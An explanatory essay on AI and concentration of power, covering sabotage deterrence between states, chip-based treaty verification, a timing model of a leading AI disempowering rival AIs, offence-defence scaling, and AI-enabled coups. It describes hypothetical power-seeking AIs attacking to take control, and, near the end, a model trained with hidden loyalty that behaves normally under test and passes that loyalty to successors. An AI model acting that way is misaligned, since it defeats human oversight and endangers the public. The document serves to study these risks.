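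Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on a first strike being effective. In the Cold War, each side protected its weapons and left its cities exposed, so striking first gained nothing. Under MAIM, the AI projects stay exposed to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and describe MAIM as pre-emption instead of retaliation. But a state could also cripple its rival's project and continue its own, so attacks meant to prevent dominance could help a state pursue it. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, points out that preventive attack might appeal to a state that already has advanced AI and wants to stay ahead.

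### What has to be true for sabotage to keep the peace

Deterrence works only if rivals can see a bid for dominance coming. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they can, because data centres are huge, cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and because most AI companies have poor security. But satellites that can find a data centre cannot show what its computers are doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states will find each other's progress harder to follow than Hendrycks and his co-authors allow. A better algorithm can improve an AI a great deal without any more chips. Governments have misjudged rivals' progress even when it was easier to follow. In September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, American intelligence still thought the test would most likely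 happen in mid-1953.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds this circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack over something it cannot yet observe to gain the right to observe it. It could instead threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, but other governments would then regard the threat as blackmail.

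Sabotage must also work in time, and Abecassis doubts that it would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it might have reached, and developers can recover from a corrupted training run by going back to an earlier saved copy. In the exercises he has seen, players acting as the American and Chinese governments sabotage each other, and both sides keep advancing. This is a problem for MAIM because if each side sets the other back by six months, the leader keeps its lead.

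Delay helps more if it slows only the leader, or if the states use the time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the decisive period to last months or years, long enough for rivals to intervene, while Abecassis thinks it may be too short for them to notice and respond.

Each government needs some idea of what the other will not tolerate. Hendrycks proposes a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no humans involved. Critics answer that nobody crosses such a line on a particular day, because a laboratory hands over a little more of the work each month and no single month's change justifies a missile strike. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that AI's large role in writing AI software was arguably an early stage of the process. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats need not be precise. American generals have never said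 exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them. This reply is more convincing for a single, unmistakable disaster such as a national blackout than for a gradual change that every leading company is pursuing openly as ordinary business.

The hardest requirement to meet is that an attack must not grow into a general war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

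As a rough illustration, suppose China counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000 and American domination as a loss of 500, and gives the American project a 40% chance of achieving domination. Sabotage that was sure to work would spare China an expected loss of 200, and sabotage with a 50% chance of working would spare it 100. If an attack carried a 15% risk of nuclear war, it would add an expected loss of 150. China would therefore attack if it were sure of success, but not if it expected to succeed half the time. Doubts about whether sabotage works thus also weaken the threat to try it. They do not make the world safe, however, because a frightened government might choose a heavier attack to be sure of success.

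Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation raise a different difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it, so it may as well try to finish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by trying, the state would spend heavily on protection, reveal hostile intentions and invite something worse than losing the project. Abecassis agrees that the threat would have to include something worse, but thinks this makes MAIM far more dangerous, because it would then depend on punishing the whole country.

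Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to leave their AI projects vulnerable. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences. They would also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND recommend nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They would make American AI resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals would gain little by attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. But if only the leader became resilient, its rivals would lose their one means of stopping it and might attack before the work was complete. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against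 racing to AGI* (2025), once projects can withstand cyberattacks, MAIM depends on missiles alone.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the prediction into three steps. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and the steps affect each other, because China is less likely to attempt sabotage if it expects the United States to fight.

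Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM as a temporary measure for some years, until states can verify a more lasting arrangement. In the forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, MAIM likewise ends in a treaty, which AIs enforce after each side has checked that the AIs will obey it. The author estimates a 25% chance of a lasting world with several powers, a 17% chance of one dominant nation, and a 58% chance of a catastrophe for humanity. In this estimate, an attempt at dominance by one power is more likely than an attempt at a shared outcome, but three in four attempts at dominance end in catastrophe, compared with one in four attempts at a shared outcome.

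### Hardware that can prove what it is doing

A treaty on AI would need a way to catch cheats. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sets out the case for relying on chips to do this. Training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could track them from the factory. A chip could also use a built-in secret key to sign a record of its work, and inspectors could check the signature to confirm that the record is genuine. A well-designed record could show that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the AI itself.

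Inspectors could detect misuse by checking a random sample of registered chips. If a state misused 1% of its registered chips, inspecting 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But sampling would miss chips that were never registered, which Brundage calls "dark compute". If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, a state with 10,000 hidden chips would need two and a half years. If better algorithms tripled what the same chips could do every year, the same run, started a year later, would take the hidden chips about ten months. For a treaty to last, its limits would have to keep falling or inspectors would have to find more of the hidden chips.

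Hardware could also enforce an agreement. Brundage mentions remote switches that would turn chips off if their owner broke the rules or left the agreement. These would ease the commitment problem, because the other parties would not have to trust a state that grew stronger to keep its promise. Its chips would stop unless they kept renewing their permission. This only works if the state cannot remove the switch or build chips without one. The switch could also make one government close to dominant, if it could turn off everyone else's AI and nobody could turn off its own. To prevent this, chips could require the approval of, say, any four states out of six. Any three states could then block an abuse by withholding approval, but no single state could shut the system down.

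Brundage expects negotiation and research to take years, as they did for nuclear treaties. He also thinks it would be possible to monitor the largest AI systems, but not every small one. Monitoring the largest might be enough to stop one state from gaining a decisive lead, but it would do little to stop an individual with a pathogen.

### Agreed ceilings on capability

A treaty could also limit what AIs can do, whatever hardware they run on. Governments or AI laboratories could agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but a laboratory would pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards.

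Such an agreement would need a way to measure capability. One candidate is perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word in a text. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so the agreement would limit capability by setting a minimum perplexity.

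But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and laboratories can easily manipulate it. A laboratory could mix each prediction equally with a random guess among 100,000 words. The perplexity in the example would rise to almost 8, but the model's first choice of word would stay the same. Such a limit might also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. That can make the model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

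A good measure would supply the clear red line that MAIM lacks. It would also shrink leads, because a laboratory that reached the ceiling would have to wait while others caught up. Someone would still have to judge whether that laboratory's safeguards were adequate for it to go further, and its rivals would have a reason to say no. The ceiling would also bind only the laboratories that joined. If a government with enough chips stayed out, the members would need either the inspections that Brundage describes or the threats that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

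## How large a lead gives one actor control: a timing model and the record of 2026

A state whose rival leapt ahead in AI could still protect its nuclear weapons if it had time to hide them and rebuild its command systems. More generally, a leader seeking dominance has to use its lead before the others catch up or finish their defences. A lead large enough to achieve dominance in that time is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom described in 2014 as technological and other advantages that would let an actor "achieve complete world domination".

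### A model of lag, attack and defence

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a single AI is to end up in control of the future. Their Lag-Attack-Defence model has two AIs that pursue their own goals and seek power. The first has a reason to disable the second before it can interfere, so the second has a reason to prepare a defence. In the model, an attack permanently disempowers a rival whose defence isn't ready, but a finished defence always holds.

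The result depends on how long things take:

- takeoff time, from an AI's creation until it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence
- lag time, from the start of the first AI's takeoff to the start of the second's
- attack time, to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time, to plan and set up a defence

Counting from the first AI's creation, its attack can come after takeoff + attack. The second AI's defence can be ready after lag + takeoff + defence. The first AI therefore wins if

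takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence, or equivalently attack < lag + defence.

Takeoff time doesn't affect which AI wins, whether it is one week or ten years, as long as both AIs take equally long and the other times stay the same. But the other times might change, since an AI that was already superintelligent when it became free to act would probably attack and defend faster.

The condition favours the leader. If a second AI takes as long to prepare its defence as the first takes to prepare its attack, the second still loses because it starts later.

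Nobody knows the real times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each one as uncertain and calculate the chance that the condition holds. The table gives their two examples, with standard deviations in brackets. The units could be days.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that one AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | nearly 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.3% |

In the first example, the attack is ready 57 days before the defence on average, with an uncertainty of about 3 days. In the second, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack, with an uncertainty of about 4 days, so the leader is very unlikely to win.

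Someone who cannot estimate the times can still use the model by ranking them. The defender can be ready in time only if the attack takes longer than both the lag and the defence. In another example, a person who expects a lag of months and attacks of days gives this an 8% chance, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92%.

Bostrom thought that the shape of the takeoff mattered too. Suppose an AI project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where progress becomes much faster, and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence in month 12, while its rival doesn't reach the faster stage until month 15. In the simple model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, because success depends only on who is ready first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it would matter if the chance of winning depended on how capable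 each side was at the time, which seems more realistic.

### When the leader might not attack

In the simple model, the leader always attacks. A leader that weighs gains against losses, like a state considering a disarming strike, attacks only if its chance of success is high enough to justify the risk. A failed attack could bring retaliation or end profitable trade. If failure did the leader no harm, any chance of success would be enough. The second AI should nearly always defend, because an attack that caught it unprepared would end all its plans.

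The result changes little if the second AI attacks and the leader defends. The attack succeeds only if the second AI's lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. In both examples above, a defence takes only 3 days, so the second AI has no realistic chance.

Uncertainty matters much more if neither AI knows which one is ahead. With the numbers from the first example, an AI that knows it is leading is almost certain to win by attacking. If it thinks it is equally likely to be behind, its chance of winning drops to about 50%, and it also has to fear being attacked, so defence looks better. In Powell's account, uncertainty about strength can lead to war, but only by obstructing a bargain, and this model leaves bargaining out.

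Rivals are also safer when there are more of them, because the attacker has to beat them all. If it had an independent 80% chance against each, it would beat all of them 41% of the time if there were four and 11% of the time if there were ten. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. But if all the rivals ran the same software, one flaw might disable them all.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave out concessions to the leader because the leader could accept them and still attack later, which is a commitment problem. They allow that the leader might keep a promise not to attack if trade with the weaker AI were valuable enough, in which case both would survive.

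### Whether several AIs would be safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI takes control, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. With very many AIs, about a tenth will share human values and could advocate for people. People might also gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

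Yudkowsky's deck of cards suggests the opposite, since in that argument each new superintelligence is another chance of disaster. The two arguments differ in what they assume a good or bad AI can do to the others. The table compares one AI with ten independent ones:

| Situation | Chance of safety if each AI is 10% likely to be good | Chance of safety if each AI is 90% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|
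| One AI controls everything | 10% | 90% |
| Ten AIs, and one good one can protect people | 65% | nearly 100% |
| Ten AIs, and the good ones need a majority | about 0.01% | 99.8% |
| Ten AIs, and one bad one can destroy everything | practically zero | 35% |

So having more AIs helps a lot if a few good ones can protect people, but makes things much worse if a few bad ones can do irreparable harm. If good AIs need a majority, having more AIs helps only when most are likely to be good. Jordan's pillage games give a reason to doubt that a friendly tenth could protect people, because a stronger coalition could take everything the friendly AIs and the humans had.

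The main objection Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider is persistent conflict. Even if many of the AIs were good, long and indecisive wars between them could kill bystanders. They admit that if such wars were likely enough, gambling once on a single AI might be safer.

They also see a drawback in trying to create a world with several AIs. More AI projects would shorten lags, but they would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and disable the ones that exist. They are more confident about making sure an AI loses a lot if its attack fails, and about keeping each AI unsure whether it is ahead.

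### How the balance between attack and defence changes

The offence-defence balance is how cheap and fast attack is compared with defence. Researchers often express it as a ratio. If an invader has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance can change when both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same.

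Their first example is an invasion across a border with ten crossing points, each with room for at most one division per side. Each defending division destroys two attacking ones. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his army evenly, while the attacker sends a full division to as many points as he can. If each side has two divisions, the attacker sends one to each of two points, loses 0.4 of a division at each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. If each side has four, only 0.8 of a division gets through. If each has five, none does, because the defender has half a division at every point, which is enough to destroy a full attacking division.

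Something similar happens when both sides look for flaws in software. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found:

| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
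| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first, when both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits, because the two sides usually find different ones. Later the extra effort helps the defender, who eventually finds them all. AI that makes everyone better at finding flaws could therefore make computers less safe for a while and then much safer. Defenders would benefit sooner if both sides used similar tools, since they would tend to find the same flaws.

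The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, a flaw stays dangerous until organisations install the repair. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) studies organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. A shortage of skilled people limits the number of attacks, and AI could remove that limit before these organisations are ready.

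Several layers of defence can cope with a large increase in attacks. Suppose each layer stops 90% of what reaches it. With three layers, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If AI made attacks ten times as common, a fourth layer would keep the number of successes the same. But this works only if the layers fail independently, and a clever attacker would look for a weakness they share.

Missile defence is an exception. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, while 100 against 100 produce ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. In a nuclear war, the side firing the missiles may be retaliating, so this advantage supports deterrence.

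In the timing model, attack has the advantage when defence takes longer than attack, and the leader then wins however short the lag is. If defence improves enough, the leader may not win even if the lag is fairly long.

### Growing without an attack

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, if its economy outgrew everybody else's. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) looks at whether AI could make this happen, leaving aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

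In recent history, economic output has doubled roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. But growth could speed up once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and still more workers. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much.

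In the simplest version of this idea, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts with output Y₀, its output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose one country starts at 2 and grows at 4% a year, while another starts at 1 and grows at 2%:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
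| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 25, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth before physical limits set in. But the gap could become very large before then.

This example ignores trade. If countries trade freely, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded among themselves, they could outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others on its own.

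Forethought thinks a country that led in AI might reach that point. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70% of world output. (The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the share would rise to 8/11, or 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

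No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips require machines and materials from many places. Suddenly cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But if output then doubled every year or faster, the leader would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

The leader's hardest problem is that other countries can copy its technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting what others had invented. Forethought points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong reasoning model by copying and improving American training methods. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by helping foreign factories build advanced robots than by refusing to. To keep its lead, the government would have to block many profitable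 sales, and many Americans would object to making other democracies poorer. A small group that had seized the state might be more willing to block those sales.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought copying would become much harder once AIs did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and be able to leak or sell them. The commenter thought even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

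Forethought also considers whether members of a winning bloc would turn on each other. If 51 of 100 equal people outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51, much like the small holders in Jordan's game. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a bloc that was a single country would have a government to stop it from splitting.

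Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined effort to stop others from copying it. Even then, the leader would not be dominant while much poorer countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country produced 90% of world output because it had better technology. Others would catch up once technology stopped improving, unless the leader had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources. The leader could take an even larger share if arriving first let it keep others out.

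A single company would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world. Suppose it controlled the best AI and owned $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world owned $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought first estimated that capital would double in about a year in the period soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible, because AI might already be far more capable by then.

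### The leading models of 2026

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic feared that its model Claude Mythos Preview could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Nolan (2026) reported on 7 April that Anthropic was giving the model only to selected technology and security companies, to help them protect important software. In effect, Anthropic used its lead to give defenders a head start. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more.

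On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

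Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

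Anthropic was a leading company, but the government had shut off its newest models with a letter, so it was not a dominant actor even in its own country. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would need to stop foreigners from copying its technology, and its government could use similar powers to do that. But these measures covered only American companies, and Chinese developers kept publishing strong models that anyone could download.

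### How quickly others caught up

By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed almost level with Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on a set of expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

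However, those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview. When AISI tested a newer version, it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that one before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend. The gap between the two models was therefore around four months of normal progress, although the uncertainty is large.

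OpenAI closed the gap on some tests by the summer. Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to twelve months to build models in the class of Mythos Preview. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported in July that GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that a version called GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed even Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated company network.

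Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on simulated networks. The gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI warned that this did not show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's jump.

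The Chinese company Moonshot released another model, Kimi K3, in July and later published its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models. One test required models to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome so that an attacker could run any code they chose. Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models succeeded on about 20, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. So open models were catching up in general but were still far behind in one of the most dangerous skills.

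Public tests can also miss models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic had at least one earlier version of Mythos Preview before outsiders knew what the finished model could do. If every laboratory waits about equally long to release its models, the gaps shown by public tests may still be roughly right. But a laboratory that stopped releasing its best models could build a lead that its rivals knew little about.

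### What these lags say about control

A lag of a few months is long in the timing model. If the units are days, the lag in the first example, where the leader almost always wins, is only two months. With a three-month lag, any attack that takes less than three months succeeds, however quickly the rival can build a defence. The 2026 record therefore doesn't show that a future leader would have too little time to take control.

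It also doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI had a decisive strategic advantage. In the timing model, an attack permanently disables a rival. Breaking into a simulated company network is much easier, and AISI notes that its simulations had no active defenders. To take control of the world, an attacker would also have to deal with armies, governments and computers that it couldn't reach. If no existing AI can do this, the attack time is effectively infinite, and a longer lead would not help.

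Defenders may also be able to find most of the flaws in a well-tested program. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this result when defenders have already made a large effort. However, most software has had much less attention, and curl may have flaws that no current tool can find.

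The same lag would matter more if progress sped up. Suppose a leader is four months ahead. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 250 times. A gap that now lets one company sell a better product for a season could then be enough to overpower everyone else. (Ability has no single natural unit, so these ratios are only illustrations.)

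### Why small leads might not last

There is also a good case that the future will have many powerful AIs, because leads are short and turning them into control takes time. To pull away by improving itself, a leader must complete several rounds of improvement before others catch up. If training a new model takes three to six months, a four-month lead allows one round at most. Even an AI that produces better designs within minutes has to wait for chips, electricity and training runs.

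Returns to further effort may also diminish. Developers have usually needed much larger increases in computing power for each further gain in performance. Suppose an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of its ability. If the leader's ability is 4 and its rival's is 1, they could reach 25 and 16, and later 121 and 100. The leader stays ahead, but its advantage falls from 300% to 21%. In the economic example above, by contrast, growth rose with size and the leader pulled away.

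A more intelligent AI would still have to turn its intelligence into power. It might sabotage its rivals' computers within days, but winning elections or buying most of the world's chips would probably take much longer than a few months. Meanwhile, its rivals could defend themselves with AIs that are nearly as capable.

Rivals could also unite against the leader. Qin's rivals mostly failed to do so in time, but AIs could communicate much faster than ancient kings and might see the danger sooner.

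The weakest part of this case is the assumption that AI research will keep working roughly as it does now. AIs could learn new skills without a long training run, or improve the software around a model in hours. If AIs did most of the research, they might also find better methods fast enough to offset diminishing returns. The leader could then go through many rounds of improvement in four months, and its rivals' slightly weaker AIs might not protect them.

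How large a lead people should want depends on what they fear more. Good computer security and close competition make it harder for a dangerous AI to take over, but they also make it harder for a trustworthy AI to stop other AIs. Someone who thinks a single dominant AI would probably be bad for humanity might welcome a close race, even though each company would have less time to make its own AI safe.

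## How a small group could seize a state with AI

A group can also gain great power by taking over a state that already has it, even without a lead over every foreign rival. Such takeovers have always required help from other people, but AI could change that.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, officials may delay an order until it no longer matters, and workers may strike. Taxpayers can hide their income or move abroad. Hobbes's sovereign rules only because enough people believe others will obey him. The Qin dynasty fell when its subjects stopped obeying.

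The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors modelled this dependence in selectorate theory. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes the *selectorate*, everyone with a recognised say in choosing the leader, from the *winning coalition*, the smallest set of people whose support keeps the leader in power. In a democracy the coalition may be about half the voters, while a military ruler might need only a few dozen officers.

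Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water and fair courts. A leader has to pay for private goods once per supporter, but a public good costs the same however many supporters enjoy it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write the leader's budget as

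R + N × r × f(g) ≥ p × g + W × z.

The right-hand side is spending, which covers g units of public goods at price p and a private reward z for each of the W members of the coalition. The left-hand side is revenue. N people pay tax at rate r on what they produce, and f(g) rises with public goods because healthy, informed people produce more. R is revenue that doesn't depend on citizens' work, such as income from oil or foreign aid.

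In the model, each supporter values public goods g and private rewards z at √g + √z. Leaving aside the effect of public goods on tax revenue, a rival who wants to win over the coalition does best to divide his budget so that an extra coin spent on either kind of reward would please its members equally. The share he spends on public goods is then W / (W + p), where W is the number of people in the coalition and p is the price of a unit of public goods, measured in units of private reward. If a unit of public goods costs as much as giving one unit of private reward to each of 1,000 people, the share is 9% with a coalition of 100 people, 50% with 1,000 and 99% with 100,000.

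The ruler can often keep her supporters while offering them less than a rival does. Suppose she needs 1,000 supporters out of a selectorate of 100,000, and pays each of them 10 a year. A rival offers one of them 50 to help overthrow her. Once in power, the rival will pick his own favourites, and the supporter has only a 1% chance of being one of them. Over ten years, the supporter can expect about 51 from betraying the ruler, compared with 100 from staying loyal.

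Public goods such as a free press and freedom of assembly also help citizens organise a revolt. A ruler who depends on taxes has much more reason to tolerate this than one who depends on oil. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with plenty of unearned revenue tended to respond to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while governments without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise. Critics have faulted some statistical tests in earlier work on the theory. Its authors accepted one criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size is important.

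AI could have a similar effect to oil. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that if AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, the government would lose its financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive. In the equation, R would grow and the tax from people's work would shrink. That alone wouldn't end democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and a leader who can lose a real election still needs a large coalition. The greater danger is that AI could also replace the soldiers and officials in the coalition, so that the ruler might need hardly anyone.

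### How often coups succeed

A coup is an attempt by people inside the state to remove its leader illegally. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts in 94 countries. (This is a different Powell from the one who wrote about the commitment problem.) They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, and 227 attempts (49.7%) met that standard. The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev counts as a failure because the plotters held power for only three days. The totals may change, because Powell and Thyne still update the data and announced substantial revisions in August 2026.

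The success rate makes coups look easier than they are. It leaves out plots that collapsed before anyone openly moved against the leader, some for lack of recruits. Attempts are also rare. A later version of the data includes 491 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about one every 25 years for the average country. A few countries account for many of these attempts, and mature democracies have almost none.

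Even an open attempt to seize power depends on people who haven't yet taken sides. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because too little of the army backed him. But a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they persuaded the rest of the army to stay in its barracks.

Replacing recruits with machines would make a plot much easier to start. Suppose each person the plotters approach has a 5% chance of reporting them. A plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has a 60% chance. Real plotters approach their friends first, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but each recruit still makes discovery more likely.

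The historical rate is also a poor guide to what leaders already in office might do, because Powell and Thyne excluded 52 "self-coups", in which a sitting leader seized powers that the constitution did not give him. A president or prime minister with an obedient AI workforce would be well placed to try one.

### Three ways AI could replace the plotters' helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and identifies three risk factors.

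The first way is through AI that is openly loyal to one person. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems trained to follow his orders instead of the law. Nobody would need to hide this, since armies already expect obedience, and a government at war might have little patience for extra safeguards. The leader would no longer have to worry that his forces might refuse an illegal order.

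The second is hidden loyalty. Someone at an AI company might train a model to behave normally in tests but serve that person's interests when an opportunity came. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty down to a version that ran military equipment. The commanders and inspectors who normally look for disloyalty would find nothing wrong. The loyalty would be hardest to detect if the company's AI were far more advanced than the inspectors' own.

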